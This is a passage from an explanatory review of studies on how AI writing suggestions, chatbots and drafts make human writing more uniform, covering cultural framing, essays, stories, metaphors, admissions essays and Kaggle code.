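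The researchers also trained a simple classifier to guess the writer's country from a text's embedding. It was right 90.6% of the time for unassisted texts and 83.5% for assisted ones. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, hardly better than the 55% it would get by guessing "Indian" for every assisted writer.

With suggestions, the texts as a group became more uniform, but the vocabulary within individual texts didn't become less varied. Without suggestions, Indian writers repeated words more than Americans did. With suggestions, that difference disappeared, and the average Indian text used a more varied vocabulary.

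The descriptions of festivals and food are the best evidence that the suggestions changed content as well as wording. One person who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. A writer with suggestions gave "the lights and sweets" as the reason for liking the festival, then mentioned family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". A writer without suggestions explained the Malabar style of biryani, with nutmeg in the recipe and raita, lemon pickle and date chutney on the side. One with suggestions praised "rich flavors and spices". Agarwal and colleagues think the writers with suggestions were describing their own culture as a Western outsider would.

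The essay study gives examples but doesn't report how often each kind of detail appeared, and some of the examples are less clear than this reading suggests. The assisted Diwali essay also mentions oil lamps and fireworks, and the assisted biryani essay names the Hyderabadi variety. In a pair of essays about dosa, only the unassisted writer explains sambar to outsiders as a "lentil soup". People writing in English for foreign researchers may adopt an outsider's view even without a model's suggestions.

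There is even less evidence that suggestions changed which foods, festivals or people the writers chose. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and always Christmas for the festival. None of the 24 unassisted Indians chose sushi, but three of the 36 assisted ones did. Three of the 24 and five of the 36 chose Christmas, almost the same share. The share who chose an Indian public figure rose from 54% (13 of 24) to 64% (23 of 36). The paper reports a fall to 16 of 36, but this seems to be a counting error. Sixteen is the number of different Indian names in its full list, and five writers chose the actor Shah Rukh Khan and four chose the former president APJ Abdul Kalam.

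### Why writers take the suggestion

A suggestion can affect a text only if it appears before the writer has decided what to say. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people right after they wrote about social media with an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. The researchers replayed each session, stopping at the suggestions to ask what the writer had been thinking. Suggestions appeared when a writer paused for one or two seconds, often to compose the next sentence. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," and sometimes typed quickly to stop suggestions from appearing.

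Participants told Bhat and colleagues that deciding whether they agreed with a suggested sentence took less effort than writing one. Many accepted anything that didn't contradict their view, including points they hadn't thought of and phrasing they wouldn't have used. They still felt in control because they could delete the text later.

Not every suggestion has this effect. Writers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment rejected most suggestions. Of those rejected, 69% were on screen for less than half a second, perhaps too briefly for anyone to consider them.

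The third part of the mechanism is how the model chooses what to suggest. Suppose that "My favourite festival is" continues with "Christmas" in 40% of a model's training text and with "Diwali" in 10%, while hundreds of other festivals share the rest. If the model drew its suggestions at random in those proportions, one writer in ten would see Diwali. If it always shows the most likely continuation, every writer sees Christmas, even though most of the training text names a different festival. A keyboard that shows three suggestions is only slightly better, because everyone sees the same three festivals.

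A writer who wants to write about Diwali can avoid the suggestion of Christmas by typing two letters. After one Indian participant typed "My favorite festival is Di", the model completed the name and added "because of". For the reason, it again favoured the most common one in its training text. Much English writing about Diwali probably introduces the festival to people who don't celebrate it, so the model is likelier to suggest lights, sweets and family than a particular household's worship. Writers can therefore keep their own subject and still end up framing it as the majority does.

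This would explain why the Indian writers' choices hardly changed while their descriptions apparently did. It also fits the finding that writers accepted 9% of suggestions in the first third of a text, where they usually named their subject, and 16% in the last third, where they were filling in details.

Suggestions might also influence the words people type themselves. Bhat and colleagues analysed logs from 1,291 earlier writing sessions and found that people who saw more suggestions about a topic wrote more about it, even after accounting for the suggested text they accepted. But the model bases its suggestions on what the person has already typed, so the influence could run in either direction. For example, someone who has begun a paragraph about loneliness will see suggestions about loneliness.

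### Two newer experiments

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the Indian and American experiment in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, with 149 new participants, similar tasks and the same model. Indians again relied more on the suggestions. The model supplied 44% of their text and 18% of the Americans'. Everyone had access to suggestions, so the experiment couldn't test whether suggestions make texts more alike.

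The study mainly tested whether a warning helps. Before writing, some participants saw a chart of the model's answers to questions on topics such as family, religion and trust. The model supplied 24% of the text for people who saw only the chart, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart, and the average similarity of their essays was 0.46 instead of 0.53. Two other groups answered the same questions about themselves before seeing the chart, and their essays were more alike than those of people who saw no chart, at 0.58 and 0.60. If awareness of the model's values made people write more individually, these groups' essays should also have been less alike, so the improvement in the chart-only group may not be reliable.

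In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) studied complete drafts instead of short suggestions, and had participants write in their own languages instead of only in English. They asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a boss. Participants wrote the first alone. For the other two, they could start from an AI-generated draft, one direct and the other indirect and apologetic. The researchers counted markers of the indirect style, such as apologies and polite forms of request, per 100 words. In the emails written alone, Japanese participants used more of these markers than Americans.

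The Japanese emails lost 3.7 markers per 100 words with the direct draft, and the American emails gained 4.9 with the indirect draft. Drafts in the style typical of the writer's own country changed the count by only 0.2 and 0.5. An apologetic draft can therefore move Americans away from their usual style, so the influence isn't limited to Western models.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. But the same pattern could appear even if participants relied equally on every draft. On average, 87% to 95% of the text in their emails came from the draft, whichever one they had. If someone whose own emails contain 5 markers per 100 words sends a draft almost unchanged, their rate nearly doubles if the draft contains 10 per 100 words and stays about the same if it contains 5.

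The same results suggest that drafts almost erased differences between individuals. In the researchers' statistical model, a person who used one more marker than others in their own email used only about 0.07 more in an assisted one. Part of that loss would occur even without drafts, because a single email is an unreliable measure of someone's style. Drafts probably also have a smaller effect in everyday use, because the researchers chose the most strongly contrasting drafts and analysed only people who had asked for both, which excluded about a third of the Americans. Prompts in Japanese also produced more indirect drafts than prompts in English, so a Japanese user would often start from a draft closer to local custom.

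### From missing words to missing concepts

A writer who uses "man" in a caption where they might have used "hitter" may have wanted to save effort, thought a plain style suited a caption, or paid attention to the person rather than the game. They may also have stopped distinguishing hitters from other men, though that is unlikely after only a few captions.

The caption experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the effort explanation, that people only wanted to save taps. In that case, their captions should have been shortest with suggestions off, when typing took the most work, but those were their longest. They may still have been saving mental effort, since they rated the task as less mentally demanding with suggestions. Counting predictable words can't distinguish this saving from a change of style or framing.

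Agarwal and colleagues tried to rule out superficial explanations for the convergence they found. Grammar correction probably wasn't the main cause, because errors fell by similar amounts in both countries. They also repeated the classifier test with small random parts of each embedding, reasoning that these would not retain the names of foods or festivals. This is weaker evidence, because an embedding usually spreads information about a word across many of its numbers. The emails avoid the problem of foods and festivals, but the most common suggestions for them were stock phrases such as "finds you well". If all the writers used the same phrases, a classifier would struggle to tell them apart even if they thought differently about asking a boss for leave.

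A new analysis of the festival essays could separate style from framing better than the published one does. Someone who didn't know which essays were assisted could record whether each one mentioned worship, food, gifts or family. If assisted writers mentioned worship less often, their framing would have changed, even if they described the other topics in more elaborate language.

More similar writing would still not be a change of concept. A woman who writes that she loves Diwali for the lights and sweets may worship Lakshmi that evening as she always has, and would probably mention it if a friend asked. Sakai and colleagues say they measured the style of emails from one session, not people's underlying norms. None of these experiments had writers sort festivals by similarity afterwards, or say what makes a request polite. They also didn't give the comparison group another shared source,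 such as a printed template for a leave request, so they can't show that a model narrows writing more than a template would.

The caption experiment comes close to testing whether suggestions still affect people's writing after they are turned off. The order of the three keyboards varied, so some people wrote captions without suggestions first and others did so after using suggestions. If the second group's unassisted captions were plainer, the habit had lasted at least a few minutes. Arnold and colleagues published their data but did not report this comparison.

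## Essays, stories and ideas written with a chatbot

Keyboard suggestions mostly finish a sentence the writer has begun, but a chatbot can supply the argument of an essay or the plot of a story before the writer has thought of one. It could therefore make people's ideas more alike, as well as their wording. Experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers gave the model different parts of the work and compared its users with different groups.

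### Essays written with GPT-3 and InstructGPT

Padmakumar and He hired 38 native English speakers with writing or copyediting experience to write essays of about 300 words on ten questions, such as "What are the most important things students learn at school?" In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with GPT-3 (a base model) and one with InstructGPT (its post-trained version), each on a different question. This gave ten essays per question in each condition, or 300 in all. When working with a model, writers could press Tab to see five possible continuations. They had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. They asked about nine times per essay and accepted a suggestion about 70% of the time, and the model supplied about a third of the characters in the finished essays.

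The researchers reduced each essay to its key points and used the homogenization formula given earlier to compare it with the other nine essays on the same question. Their similarity measure was based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. The average score was 0.1536 for essays written alone, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than the solo ones, by about 8%. The share of unique key points fell too, whichever rule the researchers used for merging similar points:

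| Merging rule | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 98.2% | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| Strict | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Loose | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| Loosest | 54.3% | 51.4% | 49.4% |

Each condition had nearly 700 key points, so under the strictest rule the InstructGPT essays contained about 20 fewer unique points than the solo essays. The phrases that recurred most often with InstructGPT, such as "selfish to pursue risky sports", largely repeated the essay question. Two writers who restate the question look more alike even if they answer it differently.

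Because the software logged every keystroke, Padmakumar and He could separate the model's contribution from the writer's. They matched each key point to the sentence most like it and credited the point to whichever of the two had written most of that sentence. They credited the models with about 40% of the points in a typical essay. The points credited to InstructGPT were more alike than those credited to GPT-3, but the writers' own points were equally alike whichever model they had used. InstructGPT also often repeated the same five-word phrases, while the phrases that people typed themselves recurred about as often as in essays written alone. The essays became more alike because of the text InstructGPT added, not because the writers' own text changed.

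The evidence for that last claim is better for wording than for ideas. The comparison of phrases includes the solo essays, but the comparison of key points leaves them out, because in a shared essay writers contribute only some of the points they would have made alone. If both models had narrowed people's own arguments equally, the researchers would have missed it. Still, writers got credit for points they took from suggestions and rephrased. If they had done this often with InstructGPT, their points should have been more alike with that model, but they weren't.

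The size of the effect depends heavily on how much of each text the model supplies. Suppose someone picks one point at random from each of two essays, and two points from the model match twice as often as any other pair. If the model supplied 40% of the points in each essay, both points come from the model in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases, which raises the overall rate of matches by 16%. If it supplied 80%, both come from the model in 64% of cases, and the rate rises by 64%. Doubling the model's share quadruples the effect, so results from people who used an assistant for a third of an essay are a poor guide to what happens when people let it write nearly everything.

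### Stories with one AI idea or up to five

A model can also make texts more alike when it supplies only a starting idea. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, another could request a single three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people each rated six stories before learning whether the writers had used AI. Their ratings included usefulness, meaning whether a story suited its audience and could become a publishable book.

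| Change from stories written alone | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (out of 100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The rises in similarity equal about a tenth of the range of scores for stories written alone, which spanned only 8.1 points. Liu and Shu still found the rises when they re-measured the stories with three embedding models. Stories with AI ideas were also more enjoyable and had more plot twists, though they were no funnier. Most of the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a test of naming unrelated words. When they could get up to five AI ideas, their novelty ratings rose by 10.7% and their usefulness ratings by 11.5%, which brought them level with the high scorers, who gained almost nothing.

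Writers seem to have stayed close to the AI ideas they received. Their stories were about 5% more similar to those ideas than unassisted stories were to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic.

Offering writers five ideas narrowed the range of stories almost as much as offering one. This may be partly because writers who could request five ideas asked for only 2.55 on average. Extra ideas also help only if writers use the choice to be different. Suppose a model proposes a treasure map in 80% of its story ideas, so that 80% of writers who get a single idea get the map. If each writer gets five independent ideas instead, only 33% (0.8⁵) will get nothing but maps, and the rest can avoid the map if they want to. But if everyone uses the first idea they get, 80% of the stories will still be about treasure maps.

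The effect can be much larger than in these stories. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI at work, describes a reanalysis of Lee and Chung's experiments, in which people thought up gifts, toys and new uses for household items. In the most extreme case, only 6% of the toy ideas people developed with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those developed without it. An idea counted as unique if no other was too close to it in meaning, so these percentages, like Padmakumar and He's, depend on where the researchers set the limit for similarity.

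Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off if everyone makes it. Each writer gets better ratings by using the model, but readers get a narrower range of stories. The experiment didn't test whether this dilemma would last, because each rater read only six stories, drawn at random from all three groups. Someone who had already read fifty AI-assisted stories might not find the next one novel, and writers would then have a reason to work without the model. The gain in usefulness would probably last longer, because a well-built story remains suitable for teenagers even when other stories are well built too.

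Rewarding originality might make work written with AI more varied. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), AI users with an incentive to be original submitted more varied work than AI users with a different incentive, on six of seven embedding measures. But under both incentives, people with AI still produced more similar work than people without it. The AI users had changed the model's text a great deal, since its first full drafts were 43% more similar to one another than the final submissions on embedding measures, and 36% more similar on measures of wording.

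### AI ideas mixed with other people's

One large experiment found that AI ideas made a group's ideas more varied. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked 844 volunteers for creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a bottle. Before answering, each participant ranked example ideas by creativity. In the control condition, all six examples came from earlier participants. In the other conditions, ChatGPT had written a few or many of the examples, with or without a label saying so. Each answer then became an example for the next participants in the same condition, in chains of 20 answers.

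The AI examples did not change how creative individual answers were, according to a model trained to predict human ratings of originality. But the answers differed more from one another when many of the examples came from AI. The increase over the control condition was 0.31 when the AI examples were labelled and 0.26 when they were not, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every value in one group exceeds every value in the other. With only a few AI examples, the increase was 0.11 without labels, and there was no clear effect with labels.

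In the control condition, answers also became more alike along the chains. The distance between them, on a 100-point scale, fell by 0.39 points per step, or about seven points over a whole chain. With many AI examples, the change per step was 0.57 points higher when the examples were labeled and 0.53 points higher when they weren't, so diversity held steady or rose slightly. Ashkinaze and colleagues think that people in the control condition were converging on one another's ideas and that the AI examples interrupted this.

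This does not contradict the story experiment, because the two had different comparison groups. Doshi and Hauser compared people who had AI ideas with people who had no outside ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who saw AI ideas with people who had just read six ideas from their peers, which are also a shared source. Compared with that group, the people who saw AI ideas did not become more alike. They also saw the AI ideas only in passing, among human ones, and never asked a chatbot for help. The researchers point out that people who meet AI ideas this way may well outnumber those who brainstorm with a chatbot. But the experiment used GPT-3.5, short answers and short chains, so it can't show whether AI ideas would keep a group varied once most of its members' own ideas also came from a model.

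### The average across 19 studies

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), the most recent meta-analysis, combines 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. According to the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), AI use raised similarity by an average of 0.334 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random AI-assisted text will resemble the rest of its group more than a random unassisted text resembles its own group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The researchers found no sign that the average arose because studies that found no effect went unpublished.

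An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), estimated a much larger effect, with AI reducing diversity by 0.863 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.398 to 1.328). It included only six results on diversity, and about 94% of the variation among them reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so their average is a poor prediction for any particular use of AI. Standard deviations also make these studies hard to compare. An essay's average similarity to nine others varies less than its similarity to any one of them, so the same shift in similarity counts as a larger effect in a study that averages before calculating the standard deviation.

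The kind of task explains some of the variation. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that De Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest effect when people proposed solutions to a defined problem, such as improving public transport. The effect was weaker on very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip, which is close to the task Ashkinaze and colleagues used. A few studies of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools spread also found that variety narrowed slightly, and others found tentative signs that the effect continues after people stop using the tool.

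De Rooij and Biskjaer told Dolan that AI "can indeed lead people to think alike". This claim goes further than most of their evidence, because the studies measured the ideas, designs and texts that people produced, usually while they had access to AI.

### Who supplies the metaphor

If the narrowing comes from what the model contributes, people might avoid it by coming up with the ideas themselves and using the model only for wording. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 644 people. About half were native English speakers, and the rest had 34 other native languages between them. Participants wrote metaphors about experiences such as their most boring class and the messiest room they had lived in, using the form "It feels like … This is because …".

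One group wrote metaphors alone. A second group received five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o before writing. A third group wrote a metaphor first and then received five explanations of it from GPT-4o. The researchers measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same subject in its group, so higher scores mean less variety.

| Help from the model | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
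|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Metaphors and explanations | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The model's metaphors made people's metaphors significantly more alike, but its explanations didn't. Dong and Yakura conclude that people should come up with ideas themselves and let AI refine how they express them.

These scores cover only the metaphor, which the explanations-only group wrote without the model. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations, similarity rose by 0.046 in that group and by 0.028 in the group that received both, and the difference was not significant. Across the whole text, "refinement" increased similarity at least as much as receiving ideas did.

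Dong and Yakura attribute this to a common style, but explanations can also differ in their ideas. Two people might compare a dull class to a long train journey, one because nothing changes outside the window and the other because the seats hurt. If both accept the first reason from the model, the second idea is lost, along with some variety in wording. The practical advice is therefore sound for whichever part the writer does alone, but less so for the parts done with the model.

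The results for non-native speakers are less certain. Without AI, their metaphors were more varied than those of native speakers. With the model's metaphors, that gap shrank from 0.024 to 0.006, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). In the two AI groups, 37% of non-native speakers chose to work in their own language and have the model translate the result. Their metaphors were slightly more varied than those of non-native speakers who worked in English (0.421 compared with 0.427, where lower means more varied). Because people chose the language themselves, this may reflect differences between the people who chose each option, and the researchers treat the result as a reason for further study, not as a finding.

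A separate group of 351 people rated the metaphors on 100-point scales. When the model supplied metaphors, ratings for aptness and explanation rose by three to four points for both native and non-native speakers, and ratings for novelty and surprise rose by nearly five points for native speakers only. When it supplied only explanations, native speakers gained about three points on each, and non-native speakers showed no reliable gain. Most writers who care about ratings would therefore choose metaphors, which creates the same conflict between private and collective interests that Doshi and Hauser described. Here too, the weakest work improved most, with native speakers' novelty and surprise ratings rising by 7.5 points near the bottom of the range and by 4.5 near the top.

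People who received the model's metaphors still wrote far more varied texts than models working alone. Dong and Yakura had three models imitate each participant, using details such as age, first language and politics. Every simulated group was more uniform than every human group. The most varied simulated group, produced by Claude Sonnet 4.6, still scored about 0.10 higher on similarity than the people who had received AI metaphors. Much of the models' uniformity therefore did not carry over into the texts people wrote.

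### Light use, heavy use and changes of meaning

In most of these experiments, the researchers fixed how participants used the model. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of the 55, 28 used it lightly, either having it write less than 40% of the text or only asking it for information and advice. The other 27 used it heavily.

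The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among heavy chatbot users than among people who wrote alone. The embeddings of heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster, while those of light users' essays were spread out like those of the unassisted essays. Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them.

Delegation would produce this result. A writer who asks for an essay on money and happiness without saying which side to take leaves that choice to the model, and many then get an essay that weighs both sides. But the researchers randomized only access to the model, and participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write, and they might have written neutral essays without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't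 would avoid this problem. If the light users were as neutral as the people without AI, the rise in neutrality among everyone with access would be about 34%, which would be hard to distinguish from chance with so few people.

In the study's editing experiment, the writers had no say in how the models were used. The experiment used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with instructions that ranged from making a general revision to correcting only the grammar. The students' revisions shifted their essays' embeddings a little and in various directions. The models' revisions shifted them further and in much the same direction, even when the models were told to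 correct only the grammar.

A change in style alone can move an embedding, so examples are needed to show that the meaning changed. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison and no longer supports the conclusion. When making general revisions, the models also removed 40% to 60% of pronouns, often along with the personal experience they referred to. The experiment gave writers no chance to check the edits and restore the original.

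Abdulhai and colleagues also found a change of framing in real use. They compared pairs of reviews for about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review by a person and one that detection software classed as AI-generated. Scores in the generated reviews were about a point higher on average. These reviews also focused less on a paper's clarity and significance and more on whether others could reproduce the work or apply it at scale. Differences between papers can't explain this, because both reviews in each pair were of the same paper. The finding doesn't show that the people who submitted the generated reviews had come to judge papers by those criteria themselves.

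### Showing writers which ideas are common

A writer who gets a story idea about a treasure map from a chatbot can't tell how many other people got the same one, which makes common ideas hard to avoid. Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, built an interface that shows writers which answers a model tends to give. It asks the model for 12 answers to the writer's request, computes their embeddings and plots them, with the most crowded area shaded yellow. Writers can add their own draft to the plot to see how close it is to the usual answers.

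Moving a slider then generates new answers further from the yellow area. To choose each word, the software subtracts a multiple of a smaller model's scores from the larger model's scores. Both models tend to give obvious words high scores, so the subtraction makes these words less likely. The software also penalizes phrases that recurred in the 12 answers. The subtraction alone produced nonsense, so the software also excludes words to which the larger model gives a very low probability.

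For creative requests, a strong setting raised the average distance from the centre of the usual answers from 0.27 to 0.50 and cut stock phrases per answer from 1.70 to 0.08. The distance among the new answers rose much less, from 0.40 to 0.49. This second measure matters more for collective diversity, because writers who all move away from the same common idea can still end up with similar ideas. Models asked for an unusual fruit, for example, mostly named durian or rambutan.

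Khan and Wester also had 16 regular AI users rate answers from the system. They gave the strong setting 3.60 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.10 for ordinary answers, and found its answers more coherent. The participants didn't write anything with the system, so it's unknown whether it would make different people's texts more varied. The map may need clearer labels. Before the researchers explained it, only four of the 16 understood that the yellow area showed where answers clustered, and six thought it marked the best answers, a mistake that would steer a writer towards the most common ideas.

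## Application essays and competition code before and after ChatGPT

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided who could use a model and gave participants little reason to care about the result. College applicants and competitive programmers decide for themselves whether to use one, often with a lot at stake, and archives of their work include material from before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Studies of such archives disagree about what became more alike. In application essays, ideas became more alike even as vocabulary grew richer. In contest programs, the code became more alike, but the methods apparently did not. In stories, news articles and research abstracts, styles converged, but the meaning seemed to be preserved.

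All this work compares writing before and after a date, which is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. Suppose the average similarity of application essays was 0.50 in 2018, 0.52 in 2020 and 0.54 in 2022. A score of 0.56 in 2024 would be the highest yet, but it would only continue the old trend. Researchers therefore fit a line to the earlier period and test whether the later one departs from it:

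y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Post + β₃(t × Post)

Here t is the number of months since ChatGPT's release, and Post is 0 before the release and 1 after it. β₁ is the trend before the release, β₂ is any sudden jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. Even a clear change in trend can have a cause other than ChatGPT. Almost everyone gained access at once, so there is no comparison group without it, and the writers, questions and rules may have changed in the same years.

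### Richer words and more similar ideas in college essays

*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compares personal statements, which are essays about the applicant's own life, from 372,793 applicants to four American universities. The researchers measured how varied each essay's words were, how much its sentences differed in meaning, and how much the essay differed from other applicants' essays. According to Georgetown University's *Creativity in Admissions*, the same group's creativity measures for such essays are based on distances in meaning and agree well with experts' ratings.

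After ChatGPT's release, essays used a wider variety of words, but the sentences within an essay varied less and the essays became less distinct from one another. An older essay about a bakery job might have moved from burnt loaves to a father's debts to a question about yeast. A newer one might use more varied words, such as "meticulous" and "pre-dawn", but use every sentence to show that hard work builds character. If many applicants make that same point, their essays also become more alike.

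Only that last change is a loss of collective diversity. An essay whose sentences are close in meaning may just be well organized. Word variety is also measured within a single essay, so a thousand applicants could each use a richer vocabulary and all use the same one. The rise in word variety therefore isn't evidence that applicants' wording became less alike.

*Impersonal Statements*, an earlier version of the paper, found the same pattern in a smaller set of more than 160,000 essays, and its checks ruled out existing trends and the pandemic as explanations. With so many essays, however, even a change too small for any reader to notice would be statistically significant, so the direction of the changes is better established than their importance.

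ChatGPT's effect is harder to separate from that of a June 2023 US Supreme Court ruling, which ended race-conscious admissions but let universities consider what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives. Essays changed most among applicants from racial and linguistic minorities, and the ruling gave some of them a new reason to write about similar themes. These applicants may also have used ChatGPT more, for example to write in a second language.

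Three controlled experiments avoid this problem, and some of the participants were applicants from the main data. An opinion piece in the newspaper To Vima describes how students uploaded essays from before 2022 and then had AI either revise them or write new ones. Both kinds of AI essay had more varied words but less varied ideas, and were less distinct than the originals, though the revised essays were more distinct than the new ones. So AI can produce the pattern even without a change in who applies. The experiments can't show how much of the change among real applicants came from AI, because someone revising an essay for a study has less reason to add ideas than someone who wants a university place.

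Moon and colleagues also propose a mechanism. In essays that people wrote, more varied words tended to go with more varied ideas, as you'd expect if writing about different topics takes different words. This link was weaker or reversed in the models' essays. A model can replace "good" with "exemplary" without adding a topic, so varied words are a poorer sign of varied ideas in its essays.

This mechanism helps explain why raters judged the later essays to be more creative. More varied words raised the ratings by more than the loss of distinct ideas lowered them. The result held when people and AI raters considered many essays together, so it doesn't depend on raters seeing a single essay and not knowing how common its idea is. The researchers trained an AI rater on experts' scores, and word variety still dominated its judgments as they gave it more essays for comparison. Its agreement with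 the experts is only weak evidence because it learned from them. The human result matters more, since it suggests that readers may not tire of AI-assisted writing even after seeing a lot of it.

*Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, an earlier experiment by Moon, Green and Kushlev, measured collective diversity more directly, by counting the new ideas that each further essay adds to a collection. Across 2,200 admissions essays, human-written essays added more new ideas than GPT-4 essays did. Changing the model's prompts and settings didn't eliminate the difference.

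### How many applicants use AI, and what it costs them

How much a whole pool of applicants converges depends on how many of them use a model. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) covers 7,462 applications, each with five essays, to one American master's program in public policy between 2020 and 2025. The program had always required applicants to do their own writing, and from 2023 it explicitly banned generative AI.

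The researchers used GPTZero, a commercial detector, and counted only essays that it classed with high confidence as mainly AI-written. It flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one flagged essay. The rate was 69.3% among international applicants and 38.6% among domestic ones. These figures are probably underestimates, since detectors are set to avoid flagging human writing and the count excludes essays with only some AI text.

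Use was probably lower among the undergraduate applicants whom Moon and colleagues studied, at least at first. Isley and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of college applicants had used AI to help with their essays, and a fifth of those, or 6% of all applicants, had used it to produce a final draft. If only AI drafts resemble one another more than usual, 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4% of pairs of essays would be affected. If the share of such essays were 30%, 9% of pairs would be affected, and if it were 56%, 31% would be. A noticeable change in a whole pool therefore requires either widespread use or lighter forms of help that also make essays more alike.

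AI use was also followed by better essays. Isley and colleagues scored the essays with a language model, in ways that matched admissions officers' judgments. After ChatGPT's release, grammar, style and clarity improved greatly, but the applicant's voice, evidence of leadership and other substantive qualities improved only modestly.

Applicants who used AI were less likely to get in. In the 2023 and 2024 rounds, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. After adjustment for about 400 variables, including test scores and recommendation letters, the gap was 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for a typical user with 2.3 such essays. Adjusting for writing quality as well raised it to 2.6 points per essay, because better prose had partly offset the penalty. Since the adjustments changed the estimate so much, an unmeasured difference between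 applicants, such as how much they wanted the place, could still account for some of the gap.

The program did not screen essays for AI, so any penalty must have come through readers' impressions. Five admissions officers each rated up to 100 essays. Given one AI-written and one human-written essay, they would identify the AI-written one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers accounted for measured quality and whether AI had written them. An applicant who wrote every word could therefore get a lower rating if the essay seemed AI-written.

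These officers' judgments seem to conflict with those of the raters who found the later college essays more creative. Both results make sense if polished vocabulary impresses readers until they suspect AI wrote the essay. The officers were also judging overall strength rather than creativity, and the researchers had asked them to look for AI.

### Contest programs and the number 42

The website Kaggle hosts contests in which people write programs to make predictions from data. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem with the same data, so a change of topic is less likely to be mistaken for convergence. Burtch excluded submissions made with Kaggle's copying feature.

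Such programs often use random numbers, for instance to divide data into two parts. A programmer can set a "seed", a starting number that makes the program produce the same random sequence on every run. Almost any seed will do, but programmers have long favoured 42, the answer to the ultimate question of life in a comic novel by Douglas Adams. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of the submissions that set a seed chose the number 42. By May 2026, 91.9% did. Use of 42 rose in the same way among machine-learning programs on GitHub, where programmers share code, and passed 70% in early 2026.

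The share using 42 on Kaggle rose by 0.31 percentage points a month before ChatGPT's release and by about 1.2 points a month afterwards, four times the old rate. Burtch writes that the rate roughly tripled to 0.92, but 0.92 is β₃ in the regression, the amount added to the old trend. The 1.2 figure also fits the 91.9% much better. Like oak in Parikh's census of one-word answers, 42 was a human favourite that became the nearly unanimous choice.

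To find out whether the rest of the code converged too, Burtch removed programmers' comments and hid the seeds, so that the spread of 42 as a seed could not affect the result. Burtch then represented each program in two ways. The first, TF-IDF, counts words, symbols and neighbouring pairs of them, and gives less weight to those that appear in many programs. It captures how someone wrote the code. The second is meant to capture the approach, and uses an embedding from Voyage code-3, a pretrained model for finding code that does a particular job.

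Burtch checked the two representations on 25 made-up programs, which combined five machine-learning methods with five ways of naming variables and were otherwise identical.

| Pair of made-up programs | TF-IDF distance | Voyage distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

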